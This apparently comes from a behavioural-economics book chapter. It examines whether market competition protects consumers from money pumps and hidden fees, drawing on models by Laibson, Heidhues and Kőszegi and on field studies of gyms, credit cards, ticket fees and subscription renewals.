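Loomes and colleagues suggest that, outside the laboratory, people mostly meet obvious money pumps in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves more through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than through consistent preferences. Someone who follows such a rule can keep a circular preference all her life without losing money because of it. Chu and Chu's results suggest that if a pump does start, it won't run for long.

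A pumper also needs information that is hard to get. Berg and colleagues knew participants' choices and prices because participants had to reveal them and then trade on them. The trader in the grocery example would need to see a household's receipts, predict when the old prices would return, and store the food until then. With 26 shopping periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, and Echenique and colleagues searched only those with up to four baskets. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing the average index over all circles is impractical for large datasets. A trader needs only one profitable circle but has to find it before the shopper's tastes change.

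The gap between buying and selling prices is itself an anomaly, but it seems to protect people from pumpers too. In the first round of the auctions that Loomes and colleagues ran, students would pay an average of £3.93 for the long shot and asked an average of £3.49 for the safe bet. A pumper who sold them the long shot and ended up buying the safe bet from them would make 44p, minus the cost of three trades. He would make £1.90 before costs if they paid as much for the long shot as they asked when selling it, which was £5.39 on average. These averages include students who preferred the long shot, so they are only a rough guide.

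A seller can also make money from Dora more easily by just selling her the long shot for $5, which earns him about $1.15 on average. The other two trades would add about 85 cents and make the profit certain, but he would need to know how she feels about the safe bet. If he sells the same long shot to a thousand people at that price, he can expect to make about $1,150, with almost no risk of an overall loss. He only needs customers who will pay too much, whether or not their preferences are circular.

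## Does competition between sellers protect consumers who make mistakes?

A seller who charges Dora $5 for the long shot can expect a rival to offer it to her for $4.90. If enough sellers compete, the price falls towards the $3.85 that the bet is worth on average, even though Dora would still pay $5. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, makes the same point with apples. Someone who believes that an apple will save her life might value it at $10 million, but the shop will charge her what it charges everyone else. She can be overcharged only if she thinks that the apple must come from one particular farm and the farmer knows she thinks this.

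### Competing to pump the same person

Laibson and Yariv's *Safety in Markets* (2007) applied this reasoning to money pumps, which they call Dutch books. They proved that in a competitive equilibrium, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The theorem covers people whose preferences change from day to day and who may be completely wrong about what they will do later. But it requires time-separable preferences, meaning that what someone consumes on one day doesn't affect how much she values consumption on another.

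Laibson's slides contain a numerical example. Suppose Ella has 3 kilos of rice for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday. Each day, she cares half as much about any later day as about the present one. On Monday, she therefore cares equally about Tuesday and Wednesday, and wants the same amount of rice for each. On Tuesday, she cares about that day twice as much as about Wednesday, and wants twice as much rice for it. She doesn't foresee this change.

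If her utility is logarithmic and only one trader deals with her, he can offer her 2.91 kilos for Monday and 1.46 each for Tuesday and Wednesday. She slightly prefers this to what she has, because it makes her Tuesday and Wednesday amounts equal, so she accepts. On Tuesday he offers to replace the 1.46 kilos for each remaining day with 1.84 for Tuesday and 0.92 for Wednesday, and she accepts again. She now has less for every day than she started with, and the trader has kept a third of a kilo.

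Now suppose several traders compete, and will swap a kilo on one day for a kilo on any other. On Monday Ella moves half a kilo from Tuesday to Wednesday, and on Tuesday she moves it back. She ends up with 3, 2 and 1 kilos, the same amounts she started with.

The reason is that whatever Ella buys at public prices is worth as much as what she gives up for it, so trading can't change the value of what she owns. If she finished with less rice on one day and no more on the others, she must have left some wealth unspent. Someone with time-separable preferences has no reason to do that, because leaving more to her later self means having more on every later day. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, point out that the theorem also assumes fixed prices that everyone knows in advance, so it doesn't cover consumers who are wrong about prices as well as about themselves.

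Without time separability, the result can fail. In an example that Laibson and Yariv constructed and Selden and Wei retell, a woman cares on Monday only about how much food she will have on Wednesday, but the more she has on Tuesday, the less she wants to save. Her preferences can be such that on Tuesday she would save half a kilo if that were all she had, but would eat a whole kilo that day. If she starts with a kilo, she does best to throw half of it away on Monday. Eating that half instead wouldn't work, because eating on Monday would also make her save less on Tuesday.

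In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) also considered transaction costs. They found that these costs make money pumps plausible again, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. Suppose Ella pays a fee of 50 grams of rice for each swap. She would still make both swaps, and would end up with 2.95, 1.95 and 1 kilos. If she had known on Monday that she would reverse the swap on Tuesday, she would have avoided the fees.

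That knowledge would also have protected Ella from the lone trader. Laibson shows that the trader can't make money from someone who foresees her own change of mind, even if her preferences conflict as much as Ella's. The trader profits from Ella only because she doesn't foresee that her conflicting preferences will lead her to change her mind.

Trade can leave her worse off even if she avoids a money pump. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 kilos of rice for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, trades at one-for-one prices, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her total is unchanged, but judged by her preferences on any of the three days, she would have been better off not trading. Foreseeing this doesn't help unless she can commit on Monday to a plan for the other days.

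Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, defends markets without assuming that people have coherent preferences. In his model, rational traders compete to make money from consumers who needn't be rational. This competition might help the professor who would pay a dean $20 for every swap around a circle of three contracts. If a second dean offers the same swaps for $10 and a third for $5, the price falls until it only covers the paperwork, and she can keep swapping for almost nothing. Sugden suggests that in a competitive market the overall effects of money pumps are "benign".

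Sugden judges a market by the opportunities it gives people, not by how well off they end up. Roughly, a market passes his test if people can make any combination of trades that they might all want and that the available goods allow. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extended the result to people like Ella, whose Monday and Tuesday selves in effect trade with each other. Her bad trades pass the test because she was free to make them. *Taking psychology seriously*, a later reply to Sugden, calls his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. It requires less than most people would want from a market that "protects" them.

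### A charge that customers overlook

Most consumers' mistakes are more ordinary than Ella's, such as opening a bank account without thinking about overdraft fees or buying a printer without looking up the price of ink. In *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) model such mistakes, building on work by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. In their model, each firm charges a visible price, which customers compare, and an additional price, which naive customers ignore when they choose but pay later.

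Suppose two firms sell slightly different versions of a product that costs £50 to make and that every customer values at £100. Some customers prefer one version and some the other, by up to £10. This £10 measures market power in the model, because it determines how many customers a firm keeps if it charges more than its rival.

If all customers understand what they will pay, both firms charge £60. With 100 customers, each firm sells to 50 of them at a profit of £10 each, or £500 in all. If a firm cut its price by £1, it would win 5 customers from its rival, but its profit would fall to £495 (55 customers at £9 each). If it raised its price by £1, it would lose 5 customers and also make £495 (45 customers at £11 each), so neither firm has a reason to change its price.

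Now suppose both firms can add a charge of up to £30 that no customer notices beforehand. Both add the full £30, because no customer will leave over it. If the visible price stayed at £60, each customer would bring in £40 of profit, and a firm that cut its price by £1 would raise its total profit from £2,000 to £2,145. So both firms cut the visible price until the profit per customer is back to £10. The visible price is then £30, and customers pay £60 in total, the same as if they had known about the charge.

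This is what economists mean by safety in markets. The general formula for the visible price is

c + t − αa,

where c is the cost, t is the market-power parameter, α is the share of customers who are naive, and a is the largest additional price. It applies as long as the result is below the product's value to customers.

A monopolist sets a visible price of £100, which is all the product is worth to its customers, and then collects a hidden charge of £30, so naive customers pay £130. Customers who understood the charge would pay £100 in total. Competition would lower both totals to £60, saving naive customers £70 each and the others £40.

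The result changes if some customers are sophisticated, meaning they foresee the charge and can avoid it at no cost. If half are naive, the average customer brings in £15 of additional charges, so competition lowers the visible price by £15, to £45. The naive customers pay £75 and the sophisticated ones £45, less than the product costs to make. Competition still returns all the money from the hidden charge to customers, but half of it goes to those who never paid the charge.

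Naive customers do worst when there are few of them. If only one customer in ten is naive, the visible price is £57 and the naive ones pay £87. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers found a similar pattern in British banking. Accounts are typically free, overdraft fees are high, and the people who repeatedly pay those fees have much lower incomes than other customers. They quote a judge who called this a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

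Research by Seim and colleagues, which Heidhues and Kőszegi summarise, suggests that Portuguese driving schools charge less for the basic course when there are more schools nearby, but that their fees for retaking the exam don't fall. Many students in a survey didn't know about the retake fees, and they also tended to overestimate their chance of passing.

### Visible prices that can't fall far enough

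If the hidden charge in the example were £80 instead of £30 and everyone were naive, competition would push the visible price to minus £20, so firms would have to pay people £20 to take the product. If the visible price can't go below zero, customers pay £80 in total instead of £60, and firms make £30 profit on each customer instead of £10.

Firms have good reasons not to pay people to become customers. A bank that gave £20 to everyone who opened an account would attract people who took the money and never used the account. Similarly, someone can accept a bonus for a new credit card and keep using her old one. The law can also prevent such payments. Competition should lead American mutual funds to offer new investors a signing bonus, because many investors ignore the management fees, but the Investment Company Act of 1940 forbids funds to favour new investors over existing ones.

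Printers also have a price floor. If a printer with ink in it cost less than a set of replacement cartridges, people would buy a new printer whenever they ran out of ink. When Laibson checked, the cheapest Hewlett-Packard inkjet cost $29.99 with its first set of cartridges, the same price as a replacement set. He calculated that the ink for printing the recommended 500 pages a month would cost $2,400 over four years.

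Suspicion can also stop prices from falling. Customers who see a product priced far below what it could cost to make may suspect a catch and stay away. They are right about the catch, but if every low price puts them off, firms have no reason to compete on price. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that customers would get a better deal if they suspected nothing.

Even above the floor, a price cut may attract mainly unprofitable customers. At the visible price of £45, each sophisticated customer costs the firm £5, while each naive one earns it £25. People who are good at avoiding fees are probably also good at finding the lowest price. If most of the customers who respond to a price cut are sophisticated, no firm will want to make one. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison found signs of this at an online seller of computer parts that got most of its business from a price-comparison site. When its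 cheapest product ranked nearer the top of the list, a smaller share of its customers bought the more profitable upgrades.

A floor on visible prices also affects what firms invent. Suppose a firm thinks of a new hidden fee worth £5 per customer, and its rival copies it at once. Without a floor, both firms would cut their visible prices by £5 and neither would gain. At the floor, they can't cut those prices, so both keep the £5. If the firm instead makes its product worth £5 more to customers, and the rival copies that too, neither can raise its price. Heidhues and colleagues concluded in 2016 that a firm at the floor will pay to invent copyable fees but not copyable product improvements.

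### Buyers who can't tell which offer is better

Competition returned the hidden £30 to customers because they gave full weight to the visible price. But some people underestimate every part of what they pay. American shops, for example, add sales tax at the till. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2009 that drinkers respond much less to this tax than to alcohol taxes included in the shelf price.

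Suppose customers in the example notice only half of any price, and there is no separate hidden charge. A £1 price cut feels like 50p to them, so it wins a firm 2.5 customers in 100 instead of 5. Firms gain less from undercutting each other, and the price settles at £70 instead of £60. Firms have no other price to lower that customers would fully notice.

Customers may also misjudge how good each product is. If their errors are random, each customer tends to buy the product she overrates most, and its seller can charge a markup because she thinks the others are worse. According to Laibson, if the errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to a million lowers this markup by only about two-thirds. The markup is also proportional to the size of the errors, so sellers have no incentive to reduce them.

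Ran Spiegler's model of quacks is an extreme case, in which several healers offer treatments that have no effect on recovery. Each patient hears one story about each healer and one about somebody who had no treatment, and assumes that the same choice would bring her the same result. If half of all people recover without treatment, a single quack will look effective to the quarter of patients who hear that his patient recovered and the untreated person didn't.

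Three-eighths of patients will pay for treatment when there are two quacks, and almost half will when there are ten, because patients are more likely to hear a story in which somebody got better. With two quacks, competition lowers what some patients pay, because those who have heard good stories about both will choose the cheaper one. But a quarter of all patients are willing to pay and have heard a good story about only one quack, who can charge them as if he had no rivals.

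Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one person who already has. They buy if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs £6 and has an even chance of paying £10 or nothing. Buyers lose £1 on average, but half of those who ask will hear from a winner and buy a ticket.

Rubinstein and Spiegler show that speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value can exploit such people in the same way, without anyone selling them a lottery. A newcomer hears that an earlier owner sold the asset at a profit, and buys it. Because the asset produces nothing, that profit must have come from another buyer. Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not apply to these people, because it assumes that they know future prices.

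### Offers aimed at the naive

So far, every customer has seen the same offer. But a firm with data about its customers may be able to tell who will overlook a charge. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what happens when a firm uses this knowledge. In the paper's example, a bank account costs the bank nothing to provide and is worth $5 to a customer if overdrafts are free. Some customers predict their overdrafts correctly. Naive customers mistime some bills and overdraw by $2 more than they expect, and they get no benefit from the extra $2.

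If the bank is a monopoly and can't tell which half of its customers are naive, it charges $3.50 for the account and $1 for each dollar overdrawn. Sophisticated customers break even, and naive ones end up $2 worse off than if they had no account. If the bank can tell them apart, it doubles the overdraft fee for naive customers, who are then $4 worse off. The bank gains only half of what they lose, because the higher fee deters them from overdrafts that would have been useful.

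Competition doesn't solve this. If banks compete until they make no profit, they return the overdraft fees as a bonus for opening an account. When they can't tell customers apart, sophisticated customers come out $5.50 ahead and naive ones $3.50. When they can, both groups do worse, at $5 and $3, and the banks gain nothing. Sophisticated customers lose their subsidy, while naive customers get their own fees back but face a higher charge whenever an overdraft would be useful.

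The effect would be different if heavy users overdrew because they valued the convenience. They would then pay more for an account with cheap overdrafts, so a monopolist that recognised them would lower the overdraft fee and charge more for the account. That would increase the total gain from trade, although the bank might take most of it. A naive customer, however, won't pay extra for cheap overdrafts because she doesn't expect to need them.

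A firm can also profit from knowing more about its customers than its rivals do. In the earlier example, the product costs £50 to supply, half the customers are naive, and the hidden charge is £30, but now the firms' versions are identical. A rival that can't tell who is naive will lose money on average if it sets a visible price below £35. A firm that can tell offers £35 to the naive customers only, collects £65 from each, and makes a £15 profit per customer. Johannes Johnen, who made this argument, points out that a firm might learn who is naive just by watching its existing customers.

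There is some evidence that firms do this. Ru and Schoar found that American credit-card issuers send less educated people offers with lower introductory interest rates but higher late fees.

### Buying what costs more than it is worth

A low visible price can also lead people to buy things they shouldn't. When all customers are naive, the visible price in the example is £30. A customer who values the product at only £40 will buy it, pay £60 in total and lose £20. Since the product cost £50 to make, £10 of that loss is waste, and the firm gets the other £10. Fiercer competition makes this worse. If the two firms' products were identical, the visible price would be £20, and someone who valued the product at £25 would buy it too.

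A lender can turn a borrower's tiny mistake into a large one. In a model by Heidhues and Kőszegi, borrowers choose a loan and later decide whether to repay on time or pay later with interest. For example, a borrower might expect to give later costs 81% of the weight she gives to present ones, but actually give them 80% when repayment is due. The lender sets the interest rate for late payment at 25%. She expects paying £1.25 later to feel slightly worse than paying £1 now, so she plans to repay on time. When repayment is due, the two feel equally bad, and she is willing to wait. On a loan of £1,000, she pays £250 in interest that she didn't expect.

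Competing lenders give the £250 back as air miles or cashback. But they also earn more from larger loans, so if all borrowers are like this one, they lend until the last pound borrowed is worth only 75p to her. Even a borrower who repays on time gets too large a loan, because lenders can't tell her apart from those who don't. In a rough calibration, Heidhues and Kőszegi estimate that the excess lending is up to half of the American credit-card market, though the figure depends on how strongly borrowing responds to its price.

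A sophisticated borrower with the same impatience would know that she would give later costs only 80% of the weight of immediate ones. She could turn the loan down, or take one she knew she would repay. As with Ella, lenders profit when a borrower wrongly predicts her own behavior.

### Why nobody warns the customer

A well-meaning firm can't win naive customers just by charging them honestly. If it charges £60 with nothing hidden, and a rival advertises £30 but hides its other charges, naive customers will go to the rival. To win them, the firm first has to explain the difference.

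Gabaix and Laibson asked in 2006 whether a bank would profit from telling customers about its rivals' hidden fees. Suppose that an account costs a bank £50 a year to run and that half of the customers pay £30 in fees they didn't expect. Competition has eliminated all profit, so the bank charges £35 for the account. A newcomer called Transparency Bank tells everybody about the fees and offers an account for £50 with no fees. But its advertisement also teaches customers to avoid the fees at their old bank. If doing so takes £5 worth of trouble, staying costs them £40 in total, so they stay. The old bank loses its fee income, but Transparency Bank gains no customers.

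Laibson calls this the curse of education. Customers would switch banks only if they would pay more than £15 to be spared the trouble of avoiding the fees. The old bank's accounts get cheaper as its number of naive customers grows, which makes it harder for an honest rival to attract its customers.

A firm with a bad product has even less reason to be honest about it. Suppose every firm sells something that costs £50 to provide and is worth £40 to customers, at a visible price of £25 that can't fall further and a hidden charge of £30. Each sale makes £5. A firm that explained this to customers could charge at most £40 in total, and would lose at least £10 on every sale. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka showed in 2017 that deception is especially stable for products that couldn't be sold profitably without it. If a better product exists and sells for about what it costs, even its sellers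 have little to gain by educating customers. The three economists suggest this is why fund companies don't explain that many managed funds are worse than cheap index funds, which hold all the shares in an index.

A firm can profit by revealing and dropping a hidden charge if the charge is wasteful to collect. Suppose a firm has to spend £10 to collect each £30 charge, and customers can't avoid the charge even if they know about it. In the example with two firms, each customer then pays £70 in total. A firm that explains the charge, drops it, and openly asks for £70 keeps the same number of customers and saves £10 on each. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would eliminate wasteful hidden prices in this way.

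His argument assumes that a single firm can educate all consumers. If it can, and the product is worth more than it costs, having many firms helps, because one with a tiny market share has little to lose by exposing the others. But one firm's confusing price list may be enough to confuse everybody. Strong competition then leads to confusion, because firms with clear prices earn little and can earn more by making them unclear. In 2018 Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on which case fits real markets better.

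### When competition protects the buyer

Competition should be better at stopping money pumps than at limiting hidden charges. The professor sees the price of every swap, so a dean who charges less will get her business. A bank customer who never thinks about overdrafts won't move to a bank with cheaper ones, so she can only benefit from competition through another price that she does look at.

Competition protects choosers from money pumps only if they can get offers from more than one trader and each trade costs very little. Transaction costs matter even in a market with thousands of competitors. Commissions and taxes caused most of the trading losses of Taiwan's individual investors, and competition between buyers and sellers of shares doesn't reduce the tax.

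The product matters more when a charge is hidden. Nearly everyone benefits from having an ordinary bank account, so few people open one by mistake, and the charge mainly affects which customers subsidise others. A fund that is worse than a cheaper alternative is a bad purchase for all its customers, however many companies sell one. Competition protects naive customers most when customers can easily compare visible prices, those prices have room to fall, and sellers can't tell who is naive. Even then, it protects naive customers as a group much better when there are few sophisticated customers for them to subsidise.

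The number of sellers is therefore a poor guide to whether customers are protected. A better test is whether customers respond equally to price rises that add the same amount to their total spending. Someone who will use 40 cartridges over the life of a printer should mind a $1 rise in the price of a cartridge as much as a $40 rise in the price of the printer. If more expensive cartridges deter far fewer buyers, people are overlooking most of what they will spend on ink, and how much they lose depends on how far the price of the printer can fall.

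## How much do firms earn from consumers' mistakes?

In 2015 StubHub, an American site for reselling event tickets, tested whether it matters when customers see fees. It showed some randomly chosen visitors the full price of each ticket from the start, and showed others a lower price with the fees added at checkout. The total for any given seat was the same. Tom Blake and colleagues report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021) that visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy. They also chose better seats, and even experienced users responded this way.

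Some of these buyers may not have noticed the fees. Others may have noticed them after spending ten minutes choosing a seat, and sensibly decided not to start again on another site that probably charges fees too. But if a buyer notices both amounts and buys a ticket at $100 plus $15 when she would refuse the same ticket advertised at $115, her choice depends on how the seller describes the price. That would be closer to incoherence, like Cleo's bets, which changed with the printing of the betting slip. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

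StubHub had shown full prices since early 2014. After the experiment, it went back to adding fees at checkout. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required American ticket sellers to show the full price up front.

The 21% is extra revenue, which can differ a lot from what customers lose. Someone who would have bought the same ticket anyway loses nothing by learning the price late. Extra revenue can also differ from extra profit, because competition may lead firms to return some of the money to customers through lower visible prices.

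### Gyms and phone plans

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for about three years. At two of the clubs, people could buy ten visits for $100 or pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member signed up again.

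Gym members who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves spent an average of more than $17 a visit over their first six months. Four out of five would have saved money by using ten-visit passes for the same visits. Those who joined early enough to be followed longest lost an average of $614 over their whole membership compared with using passes, out of $1,423 paid. Annual members had no average loss by the same calculation, though they paid about $15 a visit in their first year.

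DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people overestimate how often they will go to the gym and how promptly they will cancel. In a separate survey of 48 gym users at a shopping mall, respondents expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, while the members in the club records made about 4.2. The survey was small and its respondents weren't members of these clubs, but the cancellation records also support this explanation. Monthly members typically let 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, which cost them roughly $185 at about $80 a month.

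A member might also choose a flat fee because she knows she is lazy and wants each visit to feel free. She would then have paid part of the $614 for motivation, not lost it by mistake. But this doesn't explain why people take so long to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, though not the inflated forecasts.

Someone can also be right about her average use and still choose badly. Suppose a phone plan costs $40 a month for 300 minutes, and 40 cents for each extra minute. A customer expects to use 300 minutes every month, but uses 200 in half the months and 400 in the other half. Her average is what she expected, but she pays $60 a month on average instead of $40.

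*Cellular Service Demand* (Grubb and Osborne, 2015) found this mistake in American phone bills from 2002 to 2004. Customers underestimated how much their calling would vary and didn't keep track of the minutes they used. In a 2011 draft, the same researchers also found that people underestimated how much they would want to call on average.

American carriers later agreed, under pressure from the federal regulator, to warn customers who exceeded their allowance. Grubb and Osborne, using bills from a single carrier's customers, estimate that such warnings would have made customers in 2002–2004 worse off by an average of $33 a year, once carriers had changed their prices in response. Jiang (2014), using nationally representative data on all carriers, predicted that the warnings would help consumers on average but hurt most of them, because the gains would go to heavy users. Both results are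 predictions from models, and they differ on whether consumers gain or lose on average. In both, however, many customers can lose from a rule that stops a firm from profiting from their inattention.

### Credit cards

In the 1980s, thousands of American banks issued credit cards, yet card interest rates hardly moved when the banks' own borrowing costs fell. In *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market* (1991), Lawrence Ausubel estimated that card issuers earned three to five times the ordinary return in banking between 1983 and 1988. He suggested that many people pay little attention to a card's interest rate because they don't intend to borrow on it, but then borrow anyway. He and Haiyan Shui later found that people choosing between card offers put too much weight on the introductory rate compared with the rate that follows it.

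High interest rates could also reflect the cost of defaults, or the trouble of changing cards. The CARD Act of 2009, which directly cut fees, provides better evidence. It stopped American issuers from charging customers for going over their credit limit unless they had agreed to such fees in advance, and it capped late fees. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which banks market and price in much the same way. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of card using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest issuers.

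The fee limits saved cardholders 1.6% of their balances a year, or $11.9 billion nationwide. People with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account. If competition had been returning the fees to customers, issuers should have made up the loss by raising interest rates or cutting rewards. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that issuers raised interest rates, lent less or spent less on marketing. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out issuers recovering up to 61% of the lost fees through interest, but even then cardholders would have kept about $4.6 billion a year.

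In the same records, customers with credit scores below 620 paid fees equal to 23% of their average balance each year before the law, plus 21% in interest. Banks wrote off 31% of these customers' balances during a recession and still made a profit of 7.9%. Across all customers the profit was 1.6%, and banks lost money on those with scores between 660 and 719. Some of the profit on the riskiest customers may be compensation for risk, because two years of data can't show how much lenders expected to lose in the long run.

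The $11.9 billion isn't a pure measure of mistakes either, because someone short of cash may knowingly pay a late fee when her other options cost more. But the law required issuers to ask customers before charging them for going over the limit, and these over-limit fees accounted for most of the fall among customers with low credit scores. Once issuers had to ask, many customers evidently didn't agree to pay them.

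The law also tried to correct a mistake by requiring monthly statements to show what customers would pay in total if they made only the minimum payment, and how much they would have to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. The share of accounts paying the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

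People may learn more from experience than from a statement. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2008), Sumit Agarwal and three other economists studied four million monthly statements and found that paying a fee one month made a cardholder about 40% less likely to pay one the next. Monthly fees fell by 75% over the first three years of an account. But the effect of this learning faded by at least 10% a month, so cardholders gradually went back to paying fees they had learned to avoid.

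Fees that customers don't expect can also cause waste, by leading people to take cards that cost more to provide than they are worth to the holder. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015), in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, estimate this waste as

½ × e × r² × R,

where R is what issuers collect from consumers, r is the share of a card's cost that consumers overlook, and e measures how strongly demand responds to the price people think they are paying. Issuers collected about $932 a year from each household with a card in 2009. If those households thought that their cards were free, r is 1. With e also set to 1, the waste comes to $466 per household a year. If they expected to pay $300, it falls to $214.

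Heidhues and Kőszegi set e to 1, which means that a $90 annual fee would shrink the market by about 10%. They call this perhaps their most questionable assumption, and know of no study that measures e. If e is a half, the waste is $233. Their demand curve also implies that no household values its card at more than it costs to provide, so banning credit cards would be efficient, which is hard to believe. In a version where some households value their cards more highly, the waste is still $350. These figures don't measure profit, because the basic calculation assumes that competition has driven profit to zero.

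Mortgage lenders also choose whom to approach, as card issuers did in the offers that Ru and Schoar studied. Umit Gurun, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *Advertising Expensive Mortgages* (2016) that subprime lenders who advertised more in a region sold more expensive mortgages there, even after allowing for differences between borrowers and contracts. The pattern was stronger among less sophisticated borrowers. In research that Heidhues and Kőszegi cite, 26% of borrowers whose mortgage had a penalty for early repayment didn't know about it.

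### Forgotten subscriptions

When a bank replaces an expired or stolen card, the old details stop working, so the holder usually has to enter new ones or let her subscriptions end. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses these replacements to test whether people still wanted their subscriptions to ten large American services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

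The size of the jump shows how many people had been paying for something they wouldn't actively renew. Einav and colleagues estimate that a subscriber has an 18% chance of considering whether to keep the service in a typical month. Someone who stops wanting a $10-a-month subscription will therefore pay for four or five more months on average, or about $46, before cancelling.

On these estimates, inattention raises the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what the same subscribers would pay if they all reconsidered every month. The increase ranges from 14% to 230% across services. At the service that gains the most, the average subscription lasts about 14 months, but would last four if everyone paid attention. In a 2023 draft, Einav and colleagues found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

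Subscribers may instead remember their subscriptions but find cancelling a nuisance. Someone who keeps paying $10 a month because cancelling would take an hour on the phone may be coherent. A model that assumes cancelling is a nuisance fits the data nearly as well and implies that this raises revenue by about 120%. Einav and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, though they think inattention probably matters more. Under either explanation, they predict that making customers actively renew every six months would remove nearly half of the extra revenue.

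Both estimates take the people who signed up as given. If customers know they will forget to cancel a service, some will never sign up, and the firm will lose their business.

### Customers who see it coming

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) describes an experiment in which a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or €0.99. Some turned into paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended automatically. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month from then on.

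A reader who is sure she will cancel in time should find a trial that renews automatically as attractive as one that doesn't. But when the trial renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period. Over the whole study, including the 20 months after the trial, the newspaper had 23% fewer subscribers among readers offered automatic renewal.

These readers had good reason to be wary. Miller and colleagues estimate that people who tend to put off cancelling have an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. At the newspaper's prices, such a reader who took a free trial and didn't want to pay afterwards would pay about €175 on average before cancelling. More than half of those who stayed subscribed after an automatically renewing trial didn't visit the site in the two weeks after the trial ended.

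According to the main estimate, about 46% of readers were likely to forget, and 92% of them knew it, so only about 4% of all readers were likely to forget without knowing it. These shares depend on a model with only three types of reader, in which people either foresee their forgetfulness exactly or don't foresee it at all. The drop in sign-ups doesn't depend on the model, because the experiment measured it directly. In a 2025 field experiment by Matthias Rodemeier, which Miller and colleagues cite, consumers were similarly aware that they might not get round to claiming a rebate.

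A study of only the people who took a trial would have missed this. Among them, automatic renewal made a reader about 13 times as likely to become a paying subscriber. But that comparison leaves out the readers whom automatic renewal put off, and many readers whose trials ended automatically later subscribed under a different contract. People who ignored the danger were also up to five times as common among those who took the automatically renewing trial as among readers in general. A firm's existing customers can therefore look much more naive than the public it recruits them from. The gym study and the card-replacement study both covered only people who had already signed up.

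The newspaper's total revenue was still about 2.5 cents higher for each reader who saw an automatic-renewal offer, on an average of roughly 29 cents per reader, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. By then the extra subscribers had largely gone, and some keen readers who might have subscribed for years seem to have stayed away because the first offer annoyed them. The experiment doesn't show whether the newspaper would eventually have earned less with automatic renewal than without it.

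### What were the customers getting wrong?

Heidhues and Kőszegi distinguish between people who misunderstand a contract, people who understand it but mispredict their own behaviour, and people who misjudge probabilities. The borrowers who didn't know about their repayment penalty had misunderstood the contract. Gym members and phone customers mostly mispredicted their own behaviour. Forgotten subscriptions come mainly from inattention, which can cost a customer money even if she understood the contract and knew how forgetful she was.

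Preferences that conflict over time probably play a part in gym memberships and credit card borrowing. In January a gym member wants to exercise in March, but in March she would rather stay at home. Her preferences may obey the axioms within each month, even though they conflict between months. But as with Ella and her rice, the firm earns most of its money from her failure to predict the change. A member who knew in January that she would stay at home could buy a ten-visit pass instead. She might also have as much self-control as anyone else but overestimate how much free time she will have.

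The newspaper experiment more clearly separates having a weakness from being unaware of it. Two readers may be equally likely to forget to cancel a trial, but one who knows how likely she is to forget can refuse the trial and keep her money.

None of these businesses needs customers with circular preferences. To money-pump a gym member, a club would have to charge her to join, let her leave, and charge her to join again. Club records show that the 7,752 members in the study enrolled 8,273 times, so at most 521 of them, or 7%, rejoined after quitting. The average joining fee was about $4. Even if every return had resulted from a circular preference, the clubs would have made around $2,000 from it, less than they gained from four typical monthly members who paid for visits they didn't make.

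A subscriber who keeps a service she would not sign up for again looks more like someone with circular preferences. She seems to prefer having the service when she has it and not having it when she doesn't. Strulov-Shlain's *Discussion*, a set of slides on the card-replacement study, describes many or most subscribers this way. But the description also fits anyone who forgets about a subscription or finds cancelling a nuisance, and neither requires circular preferences. About a fifth of those who left one of the ten services for at least two months came back within the study period. Many of them may have cancelled after finishing one television series and returned for the next, which costs nothing extra.

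### Who stays in business

A monthly gym member who lost $614 typically lost it over about a year and a half and could pay it out of income. Like a salaried trader who tops up her account every year, she can go on to make the same mistake at another gym. Most households can also pay for over-limit fees, extra phone minutes and forgotten subscriptions out of income and keep making the same mistakes, though the burden is heavier for those with low incomes.

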